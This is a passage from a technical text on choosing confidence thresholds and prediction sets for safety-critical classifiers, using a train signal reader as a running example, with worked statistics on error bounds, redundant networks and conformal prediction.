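$$CC_i = \frac{\#(C = i,\ S > \tau_i,\ Y = i)}{\#(Y = i)}, \qquad MC_i = \frac{\#(C \ne i,\ S > \tau_i,\ Y = i)}{\#(Y = i)}$$

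Here $C$ is the predicted species, $S$ its softmax value, $Y$ the true species and $\tau_i$ the threshold for species $i$. The rate of correct identifications is $CC_i$, and the rate of wrong ones is $MC_i$. The remaining images are "unsure", so the correct, wrong and unsure rates add up to 1.

The best threshold depends on the purpose of the survey. To find the first specimen of an invasive species, biologists can accept some false alarms, but to measure how common each species is they need very few errors. Villon and colleagues therefore tested three goals. These are the average results when they chose and tested the thresholds on the same 13,232 images:

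| Goal | Correct | Unsure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 78.0% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Keep the most correct answers, then minimise errors | 78.0% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Keep errors below 5%, then maximise correct answers | 75.5% | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| Minimise errors, then maximise correct answers | 68.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |

The thresholds for the first goal halved the errors without losing any correct answers, because some wrong answers scored lower than any correct identification of the same species. These thresholds ranged from 0.33 to 0.9997, while those for the strictest goal ranged only from 0.9986 to 0.9998. When Villon and colleagues chose thresholds for the strictest goal on the smaller set of images, the error rate on the larger set was 2.98%, so the thresholds transferred well to new videos.

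The thresholds chosen for the second goal missed its 5% limit, even on the images used to choose them. For some species, no useful threshold may have met the limit, but the formula for $MC_i$ also has a flaw. Suppose the network mistakes a unicornfish for a damselfish. The formula compares the score with the threshold for unicornfish, the true species. In use, the true species is unknown, so the system compares the score with the threshold for damselfish. The formula therefore counts errors under a rule that the system can't apply in use. The signal reader would have the same problem if engineers compared the score of a stop signal classified as proceed with the threshold for stop.

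In *Identification of public submitted tick images* (2021), Justen, Carlsmith and colleagues used the second goal for three species of tick. They got the error rate for each species below 5%, but the system was unsure about more than a third of the images of one species, compared with less than 4% for another.

### Searching for all the thresholds together

Lin and colleagues avoid the mismatch by testing a complete set of thresholds at once. Their method, SCRIB, lists every class whose probability reaches that class's threshold:

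$$H(x) = \{k : m_k(x) \ge t_k\}$$

where $m_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ and $t_k$ its threshold. If the list has exactly one class, the system accepts it. If it has more than one, the system rejects the image and shows the list to a person.

In this design, the fallback class does need a threshold, because a class stays on the list unless its probability is below its threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.001 for stop, 0.01 for caution and 0.50 for proceed. The green light on a clear evening has probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, so all three classes stay on the list and the reader outputs stop. It would output proceed only if the probability of stop were below 0.001 and that of caution below 0.01.

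Each threshold affects the error rates of the other classes, so SCRIB searches for all of them together. It looks for the thresholds with the lowest value of

$$L(t) = A + \sum_k \lambda_k \max(0,\ r_k - r_k^*)^2$$

where $A$ is the share of images with more than one class on the list, $r_k$ is the error rate for true class $k$ and $r_k^*$ is the limit for that class. Lin and colleagues set each $\lambda_k$ to 10,000, so exceeding a limit by one percentage point adds as much to the total as rejecting every image. The search works as follows:

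1. Start with a random threshold for each class, taken from the scores in the calibration set.
2. For each class in turn, find the best threshold while the others stay fixed.
3. Make the one change that lowers $L$ the most.
4. Repeat until no single change helps.

The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so they run it ten times and keep the best result. They tested it on sleep recordings, chest X-rays and heart rhythms, with a limit of 15% per class for heart rhythms and 10% for the rest. The table shows by how many percentage points the classes exceeded their limits on average:

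| Data | One threshold, overall limit | One threshold, limit per class | SCRIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep (ISRUC) | 8.60 | 8.79 | 1.78 |
| Sleep (Sleep-EDF) | 16.90 | 16.32 | 0.89 |
| Heart rhythms | 46.23 | 7.71 | 0.90 |
| Chest X-rays | 5.67 | 13.69 | 3.71 |

The first column uses Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which was not designed to control errors in each class. The second column is a fairer comparison because it uses the same formula as SCRIB but forces all the thresholds to be equal. On the sleep data, equal thresholds did no better than ignoring the classes. The X-ray result is less certain because only 34 of the available images showed COVID-19, and SCRIB's advantage there over the best alternative was not statistically significant.

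Protecting a difficult class can increase the total number of errors. When Lin and colleagues set limits that reduced the error rate for N1, the overall error rate on ISRUC was 7.6%, compared with 4.8% for the single threshold. On Sleep-EDF the two overall error rates were almost equal.

SCRIB calculates a class's error rate from accepted images only. If the reader accepts 200 of 500 stop signals and misreads five of those 200, SCRIB's rate is 2.5%. For a reader that falls back to stop, the relevant rate is 1%, because the train also stops at the 300 unresolved signals. Engineers could use SCRIB's search for such a reader, but they should first change the denominator of $r_k$ to include all images of the class.

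### Newer methods with limits per true class

Kalan and colleagues measure each class's error rate over all examples that truly belong to it, and they train the classifier to meet the limits on these rates instead of adjusting thresholds afterwards. Their method handles two classes. It learns a region of inputs where each class is plausible and abstains where the two regions overlap. Training makes the overlap as small as possible while keeping each class's error rate near its limit.

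With error limits of 5%, the method abstained on 43% of a set of simulated telescope signals, while a 2014 method that puts thresholds on estimated class probabilities abstained on 60%. For two types of fault in electric motors, the rates were 1.7% and 28%. The older method estimated the probabilities without a neural network, so some of the improvement may come from a better classifier. The average error rates were close to 5% but sometimes slightly above it.

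In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) use existing scores and need no search. They tested software that checks passport photographs against 14 criteria, such as open eyes and a plain background. For each criterion, the system lists the plausible answers ("compliant", "violation" or both) and requests a new photograph unless it lists exactly one.

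The threshold for each answer comes from calibration examples for which that answer is true. For the signal reader, engineers would take the $n$ stop signals in the calibration set and sort them by their probability of stop, from highest to lowest. With a limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the probability at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 500 stop signals and a limit of 1%, $k$ is 496, so the threshold rules out stop for at most four of them. If new images come from the same conditions as the calibration set, the chance of wrongly ruling out stop is at most 1%, averaged over repeated calibrations. The reader can accept caution or proceed only after ruling out stop, so the same limit applies to stop signals accepted as something else.

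Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova compared this with a single threshold for both answers, set to keep the true answer on the list 90% of the time. The single threshold met that target overall, but for one criterion it kept "violation" on the list for only 37% of the photographs that violated that criterion. With separate thresholds, the average for violations was between 89% and 92% on every criterion.

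The practical advantage was smaller. These are the averages over all 14 criteria, where the second column is a share of violations and the third a share of compliant cases:

| Rule | Violations accepted as compliant | Compliant cases rejected | New photograph needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decide | 6.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| One threshold, tuned to ask for about 10% new photographs | 3.9% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
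| Two thresholds, tuned to costs | 4.8% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| Separate limit for each true class | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |

The tuned single threshold accepted as few violations as the separate limits did and rejected fewer compliant cases. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova conclude that the main benefit of separate limits is control over the error rate in each class, which the tuned rules don't guarantee. The photographs were synthetic and each had only one fault, so the classifiers could treat a fault on one criterion as evidence that the others were fine. Real photographs with several faults would be harder to classify.

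## Setting thresholds for combinations of outputs

A separate threshold for each class still does not account for whether the remaining probability belongs to caution or to stop. Engineers can include this information by judging several outputs together, as one output combination.

### The top two classes

The simplest combination is the top class $k$ and the runner-up $j$. Suppose that the system can only choose between the top class and the fallback class $s$, and that all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. The cost table then gives a threshold for each pair:

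$$t_{k,j} = \frac{H(k,j) - H(s,j)}{H(k,j) - H(s,j) + H(s,k)}$$

The numerator is the extra cost of outputting $k$ instead of falling back when the true class is $j$. $H(s,k)$ is the cost of falling back when the top class was right. For the signal reader, the first three results match the thresholds already derived from the cost table:

| Top class | Runner-up | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
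| Proceed | Stop | 1000/1001 | 0.9990 |
| Proceed | Caution | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| Caution | Stop | 200/201 | 0.9950 |
| Caution | Proceed | – | none |

When the classifier's top output is caution and the runner-up is proceed, caution needs no threshold, because the penalty for slowing down at a proceed signal is 0.5, while the penalty for stopping at either signal is 1.

It is unsafe to check only the runner-up, though. Take an image with probabilities of 0.92 for proceed, 0.07 for caution and 0.01 for stop. Proceed passes the threshold of 0.900, but its expected cost is 10.7, compared with 0.99 for stop. The system should instead compare proceed with each of the other classes in turn:

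$$\frac{p_{\text{proceed}}}{p_{\text{proceed}} + p_{\text{stop}}} \ge 0.9990 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{p_{\text{proceed}}}{p_{\text{proceed}} + p_{\text{caution}}} \ge 0.900$$

The first fraction is 0.989 for this image, so the reader outputs "stop". The two checks are still slightly too lenient because each leaves out the third class. An image can pass both checks even when "proceed" has up to 1.9 times the expected loss of "stop".

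Engineers who have calibrated probabilities for every class can compare expected costs directly instead of setting thresholds for pairs of classes. Pair thresholds are more useful when the scores rank images well but aren't calibrated. Engineers can group the calibration set by top class and runner-up, and find each group's threshold by counting errors. This is easy with three classes, but a classifier for 43 road signs has 1,806 such pairs, and most of the groups would be almost empty. Only a few pairs can have their own threshold, so engineers have to find the ones that matter.

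Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, propose a way to do this. Their matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each class that the network might confuse it with. They fill it in as follows:

1. Find the average softmax output for each class, as for the distance score.
2. Adjust these averages with a clustering algorithm. In their test, this moved none of them by more than 0.0003.
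3. For each true class $y$ and each other class $c$, find the test image of class $y$ whose output is closest to the average for $c$. Record the distance as $D_{y,c}$.
4. Take the reciprocal of each distance, so that short distances give large values, and divide it by the total for the row:

$$L_{y,c} = \frac{1/D_{y,c}}{\sum_{c' \ne y} 1/D_{y,c'}}$$

Suppose the stop image closest to the caution average is 0.2 away from it, and the stop image closest to the proceed average is 0.6 away. The row for stop is then 0.75 for caution and 0.25 for proceed. Stop signals are more likely to look like caution signals, but reading them as proceed costs 1,000 instead of 200. Multiplying the entries by these costs gives 150 for caution and 250 for proceed, so when stop is the runner-up, the threshold still needs to be stricter for proceed than for caution.

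Sikar and colleagues tested the matrix on handwritten digits with 12 kinds of disturbance, such as blur and noise, at 10 strengths each. They compared the matrix with a count of errors on undisturbed digits. Both showed that the network tended to misclassify 7 as 2. The most common error in the count was misclassifying 9 as 7, but this error did not have a high value in the matrix.

The matrix seems more useful for finding pairs to investigate than for setting thresholds. Each entry depends on a single image, so one wrong label can change it. Each row also adds up to 1, even for a class that the network almost never misreads, so distances of 0.02 and 0.06 would give the same row as 0.2 and 0.6. Sikar and colleagues suggest using the matrix to set decision thresholds but don't derive any, so engineers still have to get them from costs or counted errors.

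### Two networks that answer the same question

Engineers can also give the same image to two networks and combine their answers. For the signal reader, a simple rule is to output the more cautious answer, and to output stop if either network's prediction is below its threshold. An asterisk marks the combinations that the system should also flag:

| First network | Second: stop | Second: caution | Second: proceed | Second: below threshold |
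|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | stop | stop* | stop* | stop* |
| Caution | stop* | caution | caution* | stop* |
| Proceed | stop* | caution* | proceed | stop* |
| Below threshold | stop* | stop* | stop* | stop* |

With this rule, a critical error occurs only if both networks output a less cautious signal than the true one. Overly cautious outputs become more common because a mistake by either network can cause one. A stricter system could output stop whenever the networks disagree, but it would stop the train more often when the true signal is caution or proceed.

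Agreement between two networks may justify a lower threshold for each, but only if their errors are independent. On a line with equal numbers of stop and proceed signals, and no others, the reader needs odds of 1,000 to 1 to accept proceed. If the errors are independent, the odds multiply, so two networks with odds of 31.6 to 1 each would be enough. This lowers each threshold from 0.9990 to 0.969.

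A design for detecting obstacles on railway tracks depends on the same assumption. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, consider freight trains that run with no staff on board at up to 120 km/h. Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and it reports a fault if they disagree for long. The hazard calculation has four steps:

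1. Assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles.
2. A module misses an obstacle only if both channels do, which has a probability of $0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016$.
3. The train has three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. The probability that all three miss an obstacle is $0.0016^3 \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-9}$.
4. If an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day, the hazard rate is $\frac{2}{24} \times 4.1 \times 10^{-9} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour.

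This is almost 300 times lower than the limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour. The same formula gives about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ for a single module, although the paper reports $6 \times 10^{-5}$. Both figures are far above the limit, so the design is acceptable only if all six channels fail independently.

Gleirscher and colleagues give the two channels separate processors, power supplies and wiring. They expect at least one channel to detect when fog or snow has made its images useless, which would stop the train. To check that the channels don't classify images in similar ways, they propose finding the pixels that were essential to each channel's output, then testing whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent.

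That test could easily mislead. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test may indicate dependence between channels that work well. Channels that rely on different pixels can still both miss a dark object in a shadow. Gleirscher and colleagues also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, which don't include the errors of an imperfectly trained network.

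Channels can fail together even if they share no parts, because some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing an easy obstacle and a 31% chance of missing a hard one, and one obstacle in ten is hard. Each channel still misses 4% of obstacles overall, but the chance that both channels of a module miss the same obstacle is now about 1% instead of 0.16%. The chance that all six channels miss it is about 0.009%, which gives a hazard rate of $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, 74 times the limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the beta-binomial model, which allows for such dependence, as an alternative to a model that assumes independence.

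Channels can also fail from a single shared cause, such as a dirty windscreen in front of both cameras. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) treats the probability of such a failure, $q_{cc}$, separately from the channels' own failure probabilities, $q_1$ and $q_2$. The probability that both channels fail is then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\, q_1 q_2$$

If a shared cause defeats both channels for 1% of obstacles, and each channel misses 4% of the rest, both miss 1.16% of obstacles, about seven times the rate calculated by assuming the channels fail independently. In the full six-channel design, the hazard rate would exceed the limit if a shared cause defeated all six channels for more than about one obstacle in 830,000.

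Errors in real networks do overlap heavily. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, ran pairs of networks on 10,000 handwritten digits. They used fully connected networks and convolutional ones, which are better suited to images. The fourth column below shows how often both networks would be wrong if their errors were independent:

| Pair | Error rates | Same wrong answer | Both wrong if independent | Networks disagree |
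|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 1.60% and 1.51% | 1.12% | 0.024% | 0.73% |
| Two convolutional | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.002% | 0.46% |
| One of each | 1.60% and 0.42% | 0.19% | 0.007% | 1.58% |

The two convolutional networks gave the same wrong answer for 21 digits. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 0.2 digits. Pairing a convolutional network with a fully connected one reduced the shared errors only slightly and more than tripled the disagreements. Voting still halved the error rate compared with the better convolutional network, but the resulting rate was far above the product of the two networks' error rates.

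Classifiers that work differently share fewer errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of classifier on the same photographs. Errors were strongly correlated between two convolutional networks but only weakly between those networks and the other kinds. This supports using conventional image processing in one of the railway channels. Radar would differ even more from a camera, although *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that different sensor principles often reduce shared influences without removing them entirely.

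Networks often make the same errors, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.67 within a family of similar models and 0.53 between families. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, the best model was right but the majority was wrong. Voting first within each family and then between families raised accuracy on those questions from 0% to 26%.

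Engineers can avoid assuming that the two networks err independently by running both on the same calibration images and counting their joint errors. For the signal reader, they would give the joint answer the lower of the two certainty scores. They would then look for the lowest threshold at which the two networks together misclassify few enough stop signals as "proceed".

Networks can also work in sequence instead of voting. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues trained three classifiers for German road signs, each with a second network that predicts whether its answer will be right. If that prediction is 0.9 or lower, the image goes to the next classifier. The system rejects an image if all three predictions are 0.9 or lower. The first classifier alone was right on 62.5% of the images and wrong on 37.5%. The full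 sequence was right on 64.1% and wrong on 7.9%, and it rejected the other 28.0%.

Most of this improvement came from letting the first stage withhold answers. The later stages accepted 1,739 more images and got 17% of them wrong, compared with 10% of those the first stage accepted. Images that reach a later stage are harder, so a threshold that suits the first stage may be too low for the next.

### Several outputs that one decision needs

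Where tracks run side by side, a signal reader has to know which track a light is for as well as its colour. *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026) describes the same problem on roads, where a car needs to know the colour of a traffic light and whether the light applies to the car's intended manoeuvre.

Let $E_1$ be the event that the colour is wrong, and $E_2$ the event that the track is wrong. The joint result is wrong if either happens:

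$$P(E_1 \cup E_2) = P(E_1) + P(E_2) - P(E_1 \cap E_2) \le P(E_1) + P(E_2)$$

The joint error rate is at most the sum of the separate error rates, whether or not the errors are independent. If each of two outputs is wrong for 0.5% of images, the joint result is wrong for at most 1%. Assuming independence would only reduce this to 0.9975%.

Errors that tend to occur together help a system that needs both outputs to be right, but hurt one that uses one output as a backup for the other. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calculates both effects for two steps with a 5% error rate each, using a correlation measured in an AI agent. The chance that at least one step fails is 8.33%, compared with 9.75% if the errors were independent. The chance that both fail is 1.67%, compared with 0.25%.

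The sum rule holds only if both error rates are shares of all images, because the reader accepts each output on a different set of images. Suppose that in 1,000 images the reader accepts 900 colours, of which 4 are wrong, and 600 track assignments, of which 3 are wrong. The selective risks are 0.44% and 0.5%. If the reader accepts both outputs for only 550 images, all seven errors could be among them, giving a joint selective risk of 1.3%, which is more than the sum of the two separate risks. As a share of all images, the errors are still at most 0.7%, which is within the sum rule's limit.

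Engineers can use the sum rule to divide a total error limit among the outputs. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, do this for systems that find objects in an image and classify them. Such a system first discards boxes with low scores, then adds a margin around each remaining box and lists its plausible classes. If the location may be wrong at a rate of $\alpha_{\text{loc}}$ and the class at a rate of $\alpha_{\text{cls}}$, the joint limit is

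$$\alpha_{\text{tot}} = \alpha_{\text{loc}} + \alpha_{\text{cls}}$$

A more difficult or less important output can have a larger share of the total. Engineers must choose the shares before they look at the calibration data, because otherwise they could pick a split that only happened to suit those examples. If the system discards the box around a signal in the first step, no margin or list of classes can correct the error, so the limits for location and class must each be larger than the limit for the first step.

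It is tempting to set a threshold for every joint result instead, but the number of joint results grows very quickly. This table shows how 10,000 calibration images would be divided on average:

| Outputs combined | Joint results | Images for each |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (3 classes) | 3 | 3,333 |
| Colour, this track or another (2) | 6 | 1,667 |
| The same, with steady or flashing (2) | 12 | 833 |
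| The same, with speed limit shown (5) | 60 | 167 |
| All four outputs from two networks | 3,600 | 3 |

Rare combinations would get far fewer images than the average. Separate thresholds for the four outputs of one network would need only $3 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 12$ groups instead of 60.

Some outputs have to be judged together. When it is unclear which track a light is for, the cautious assumption is that a red light applies to the classifier's own train and a green light does not. Engineers therefore have to consider the colour when they choose the fallback answer for the track.

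Combinations for which the train stops anyway need no threshold, which leaves only 4 of the 16 combinations in the table for two networks. Engineers can further reduce the number of groups by pooling combinations with the same output and equally serious errors, such as a steady and a flashing green light if the train would respond to both in the same way.

Pooling can also hide a dangerous combination, just as an overall error rate can hide a rare class. One compromise is to estimate the rate for a small group from both its own errors and the pool's:

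$$\hat{r} = \frac{e + m\, r_{\text{pool}}}{n + m}$$

Here $e$ is the number of errors among the group's $n$ images, and $m$ is the weight of the pool. With no errors in 20 images, a pool rate of 2% and a weight of 100, the estimate is 1.7% instead of 0%. As the group grows, its own error rate affects the estimate more. The weight is a judgment, so this estimate doesn't guarantee that the group meets a limit.

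### Sets of plausible classes

A classifier can also list every plausible class and let the system choose an action that suits all of them. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, give the example of a person walking beside a bicycle. A fast network gives probabilities of 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car, although the person is a pedestrian.

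In their design, a slower reasoning process can examine such an image if there is time. If there isn't, the network passes on the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95, which here contains cyclist and pedestrian. If the car then acts safely for both, it will be safe at least 95% of the time, provided the probabilities are calibrated. This may make the car more cautious than necessary. Raising the limit to 0.99 would reduce the remaining risk of up to one in 20, but it would also add "car" to the set, which makes a suitable action harder to find.

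Split conformal prediction builds such sets without needing calibrated probabilities. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, explain the method and use it to draw boxes around French railway signals. For the classes of a signal, it could work like this:

1. Choose the largest acceptable chance, $\alpha$, that the set leaves out the true class.
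2. For each of the $n$ images in the calibration set, subtract the probability of the true class from 1. A high result means that the network found the true class unlikely.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest, and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the limit $q$.
4. For a new image, include every class $y$ for which $1 - p_y \le q$.

With 999 calibration images and a 1% limit, $q$ is the result at position 990. If $q$ is 0.97, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.03. The set for the green light on a clear evening, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, then contains only proceed, while the set for the green light in low sun contains all three classes.

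The method works because, if there are no ties, a new image from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions in the sorted list. It has a 99% chance of falling at or below position 990 of 1,000, and in that case the set contains its true class. The 99% chance holds even if the network is badly overconfident, although a poor network will produce larger sets.

The signal reader can then output the most cautious class in the set $C(x)$, or stop if the set is empty. If the set contains the true class, the output is at least as cautious as the truth, so it cannot be a critical error. A critical error can therefore happen only if the set leaves out the true class:

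$$P(\text{critical error}) \le P(y \notin C(x)) \le \alpha$$

SCRIB rejects an image if its prediction set has more than one class, but a rule that picks the safest class in the set can choose an intermediate output. With probabilities of 0.005 for stop, 0.45 for caution and 0.545 for proceed, the set contains caution and proceed, so the train slows down instead of stopping.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the classes can be fully ordered by caution, so every set of classes has a most cautious member. This fails for a set that contains only "turn left" and "turn right", because neither is more cautious than the other.

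The second is that the calibration images resemble the images the reader will process in use. The dataset of Andéol and colleagues has 3,414 images from videos of 41 railway lines. They kept frames at least five seconds apart to avoid repeated pictures of the same signal, but images from one line still share weather, camera and scenery. If engineers calibrated the reader on these lines and used it on a new one, the new images would be more likely to take some positions in the sorted list than others.

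The guarantee is also an average over images and over possible calibration sets. If stop signals are 30% of all images, a 1% limit still allows the reader to misread up to 3.3% of stop signals. Engineers who need a limit for stop signals alone should use the version with separate limits.

The rule is also stricter than necessary. A set that leaves out the true class "proceed" counts towards the 1%, even though the train can then only slow down or stop needlessly. Engineers can count only critical errors by using conformal risk control, an extension that Andéol and colleagues also describe. The engineers enlarge the sets until the number of critical errors among the $n$ calibration images, plus one, is at most $\alpha(n+1)$. With 999 images and a 1% limit, they can allow nine critical errors.

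If the classes have no full order, the system can apply the minimax test to the classes in the set:

$$a = \arg\min_a \max_{y \in C(x)} H(a, y)$$

For the signal reader's cost table, this gives the same output as choosing the most cautious member of the set, whatever the set contains. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves a similar guarantee for the general rule. If the set contains the true class with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the probability that the harm exceeds the worst case calculated for the set is at most $\alpha$. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show that the general rule is the best one for a cautious decision-maker who knows only that the sets contain the true class often enough on average. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds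 that their result applies for $\alpha$ up to one half, which covers any sensible safety limit.

The general rule limits the harm but may not make it small. In the example of a burning train in a tunnel, when the set contains both "stop" and "proceed", the output is "stop", and the guarantee is only that the harm will rarely exceed 200. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that their design has the same limit, since there may be no action that is safe for every class in the set.

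## How much test data a threshold needs

A threshold that lets no errors through on the calibration set can still let them through in use. If the signal reader misclassifies one in 1,000 accepted images on average, it has a 37% chance of classifying 1,000 accepted images without a mistake. Engineers therefore need to know how high the true error rate could be, given the test results.

### From zero errors to a bound

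Let $p$ be the true error rate among accepted decisions. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that an error-free test leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If the true error rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no errors in the test would be less than 5%, so statisticians say the bound has 95% confidence.

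A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 accepted cases without an error, and a bound of 0.01% requires 29,956. If the requirement concerns stop signals that the reader accepts as something else, $n$ is the number of stop signals in the test. If 30% of the images show stop signals, the test set needs about 10,000 images to include 2,995 of them.

If the test does contain errors, engineers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $k$ errors in $n$ cases and an allowance of $\delta$, it is the value of $b$ that solves

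$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true rate is $b$. A 0.1% bound takes about 4,740 cases with one error, 6,300 with two, and 10,500 with five. Engineers should fix the test size in advance. If they plan to stop at 2,995 cases when there are no errors but continue to 4,740 when there is one, the reader gets two chances to pass, and the overall chance of wrongly passing it can exceed 5%.

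The bounds are often much higher than the measured rates. In the invented test of 1,000 images, the reader accepted three of 300 stop signals as caution or proceed, a rate of 1%, but the bound is 2.6%. The proceed threshold of 0.95 was chosen earlier because it gave only five errors in 520 accepted images, but its bound is 2.0%, twice its target.

### The price of several thresholds

Suppose the reader has five thresholds for different output combinations, and the engineers want all five bounds to hold at once. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so allowing each a 1% chance of failure keeps the total at or below 5% (the Bonferroni correction). Each threshold then needs 4,603 accepted cases without an error for a bound of 0.1%, or 23,015 in total if the five groups share no images.

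Searching for a good threshold also takes more test data, even if the engineers use only one in the end. If 20 thresholds each have a true error rate of 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of showing no errors on 300 accepted images. If each had its own 300 images, the chance that at least one showed no errors would be 63%. On shared images the chance is lower, because the thresholds accept many of the same predictions, but it can still be well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction is valid however much the results overlap.

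The cost rises slowly with the number of thresholds, because it depends on a logarithm:

| Thresholds tried | Allowance for each | Error-free cases for 0.1% | Error-free cases for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 5 | 1% | 4,603 | 46,050 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 7,598 | 76,006 |
| 315 | 0.016% | 8,744 | 87,479 |

The last row uses the 315 rules in *ShiftGuard*, which tried five certainty scores with 21 thresholds each on calibration sets of three sizes. Even with a loose target of 5% error, a rule needed 171 accepted images with no errors to qualify, compared with 59 if there had been only one rule. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores had no threshold that qualified. With 1,000, the best threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and misclassified 2.05% of those it accepted, well below the 5% limit.

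Engineers can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled images and testing only that threshold on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee for both approaches. The separate test can use the whole 5% allowance, but it needs more data, and the engineers can't adjust the threshold if it fails.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's search

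Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the number of thresholds to test by using a binary search. Their method takes a trained network, a certainty score, a target error rate $r^*$, an allowance $\delta$ and $m$ labelled examples:

1. Sort the examples by certainty score.
2. Take the score in the middle of the remaining range as the threshold.
3. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound with an allowance of $\delta / \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$.
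4. If the bound is below $r^*$, continue in the lower half of the range, to accept more. Otherwise, continue in the upper half.
5. After $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps, so each step gets a thirteenth of the allowance. The last threshold may narrowly miss the target, so engineers should check the returned bound before they use the threshold.

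The proof has a gap because it assumes the 13 thresholds were fixed in advance. Each step of the search depends on the errors found in earlier steps, so the search could have reached any of thousands of thresholds. The gap matters little if the true error rate rises steadily as the threshold falls. The search can then go wrong only by accepting a bad threshold on the path of at most 13 steps that it would take if it knew the true error rates. This argument fails if the error rate goes up and down as the threshold falls.

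On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images for the search, another 5,000 for testing and an allowance of 0.1%. For a target of 1%, they reported a bound of 0.99%, a test error of 0.92% and coverage of 78.6%. The bound seems too low, because the threshold accepted about 3,900 images in the search set, including about 31 errors, and the formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts. Even without dividing the allowance by 13, the bound would be 1.3%. The reported bounds for the five other targets are also too low. The test errors were below all six targets, but the search data don't support 99.9% confidence that the true error rates are below them too.

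### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, turned the choice of a threshold into a series of hypothesis tests. The method also works for error rates that go up and down, and for several thresholds at once:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data. A setting can be one threshold or a combination, such as one for caution and one for proceed.
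2. For each setting, assume that its true error rate is above the limit $\alpha$.
3. Compute a p-value, which is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$. For a classifier with a reject option, this is the sum in the Clopper–Pearson formula with $b = \alpha$.
4. Keep the settings whose p-values are low enough, using a correction that limits the chance of keeping any bad setting to $\delta$.
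5. Use any setting that remains, for example the one with the highest coverage. If none remains, the method returns no setting.

With the Bonferroni correction, a p-value is low enough if it is at most $\delta$ divided by the number of settings. Fixed sequence testing can be much less demanding. Engineers order the settings in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and test each at the full $\delta$ until one fails.

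The four candidate thresholds for proceed show the difference. Suppose the engineers had listed them in advance, with a limit of 1% and an allowance of 5%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.97 | 440 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 520 | 5 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 560 | 9 | 0.94 |

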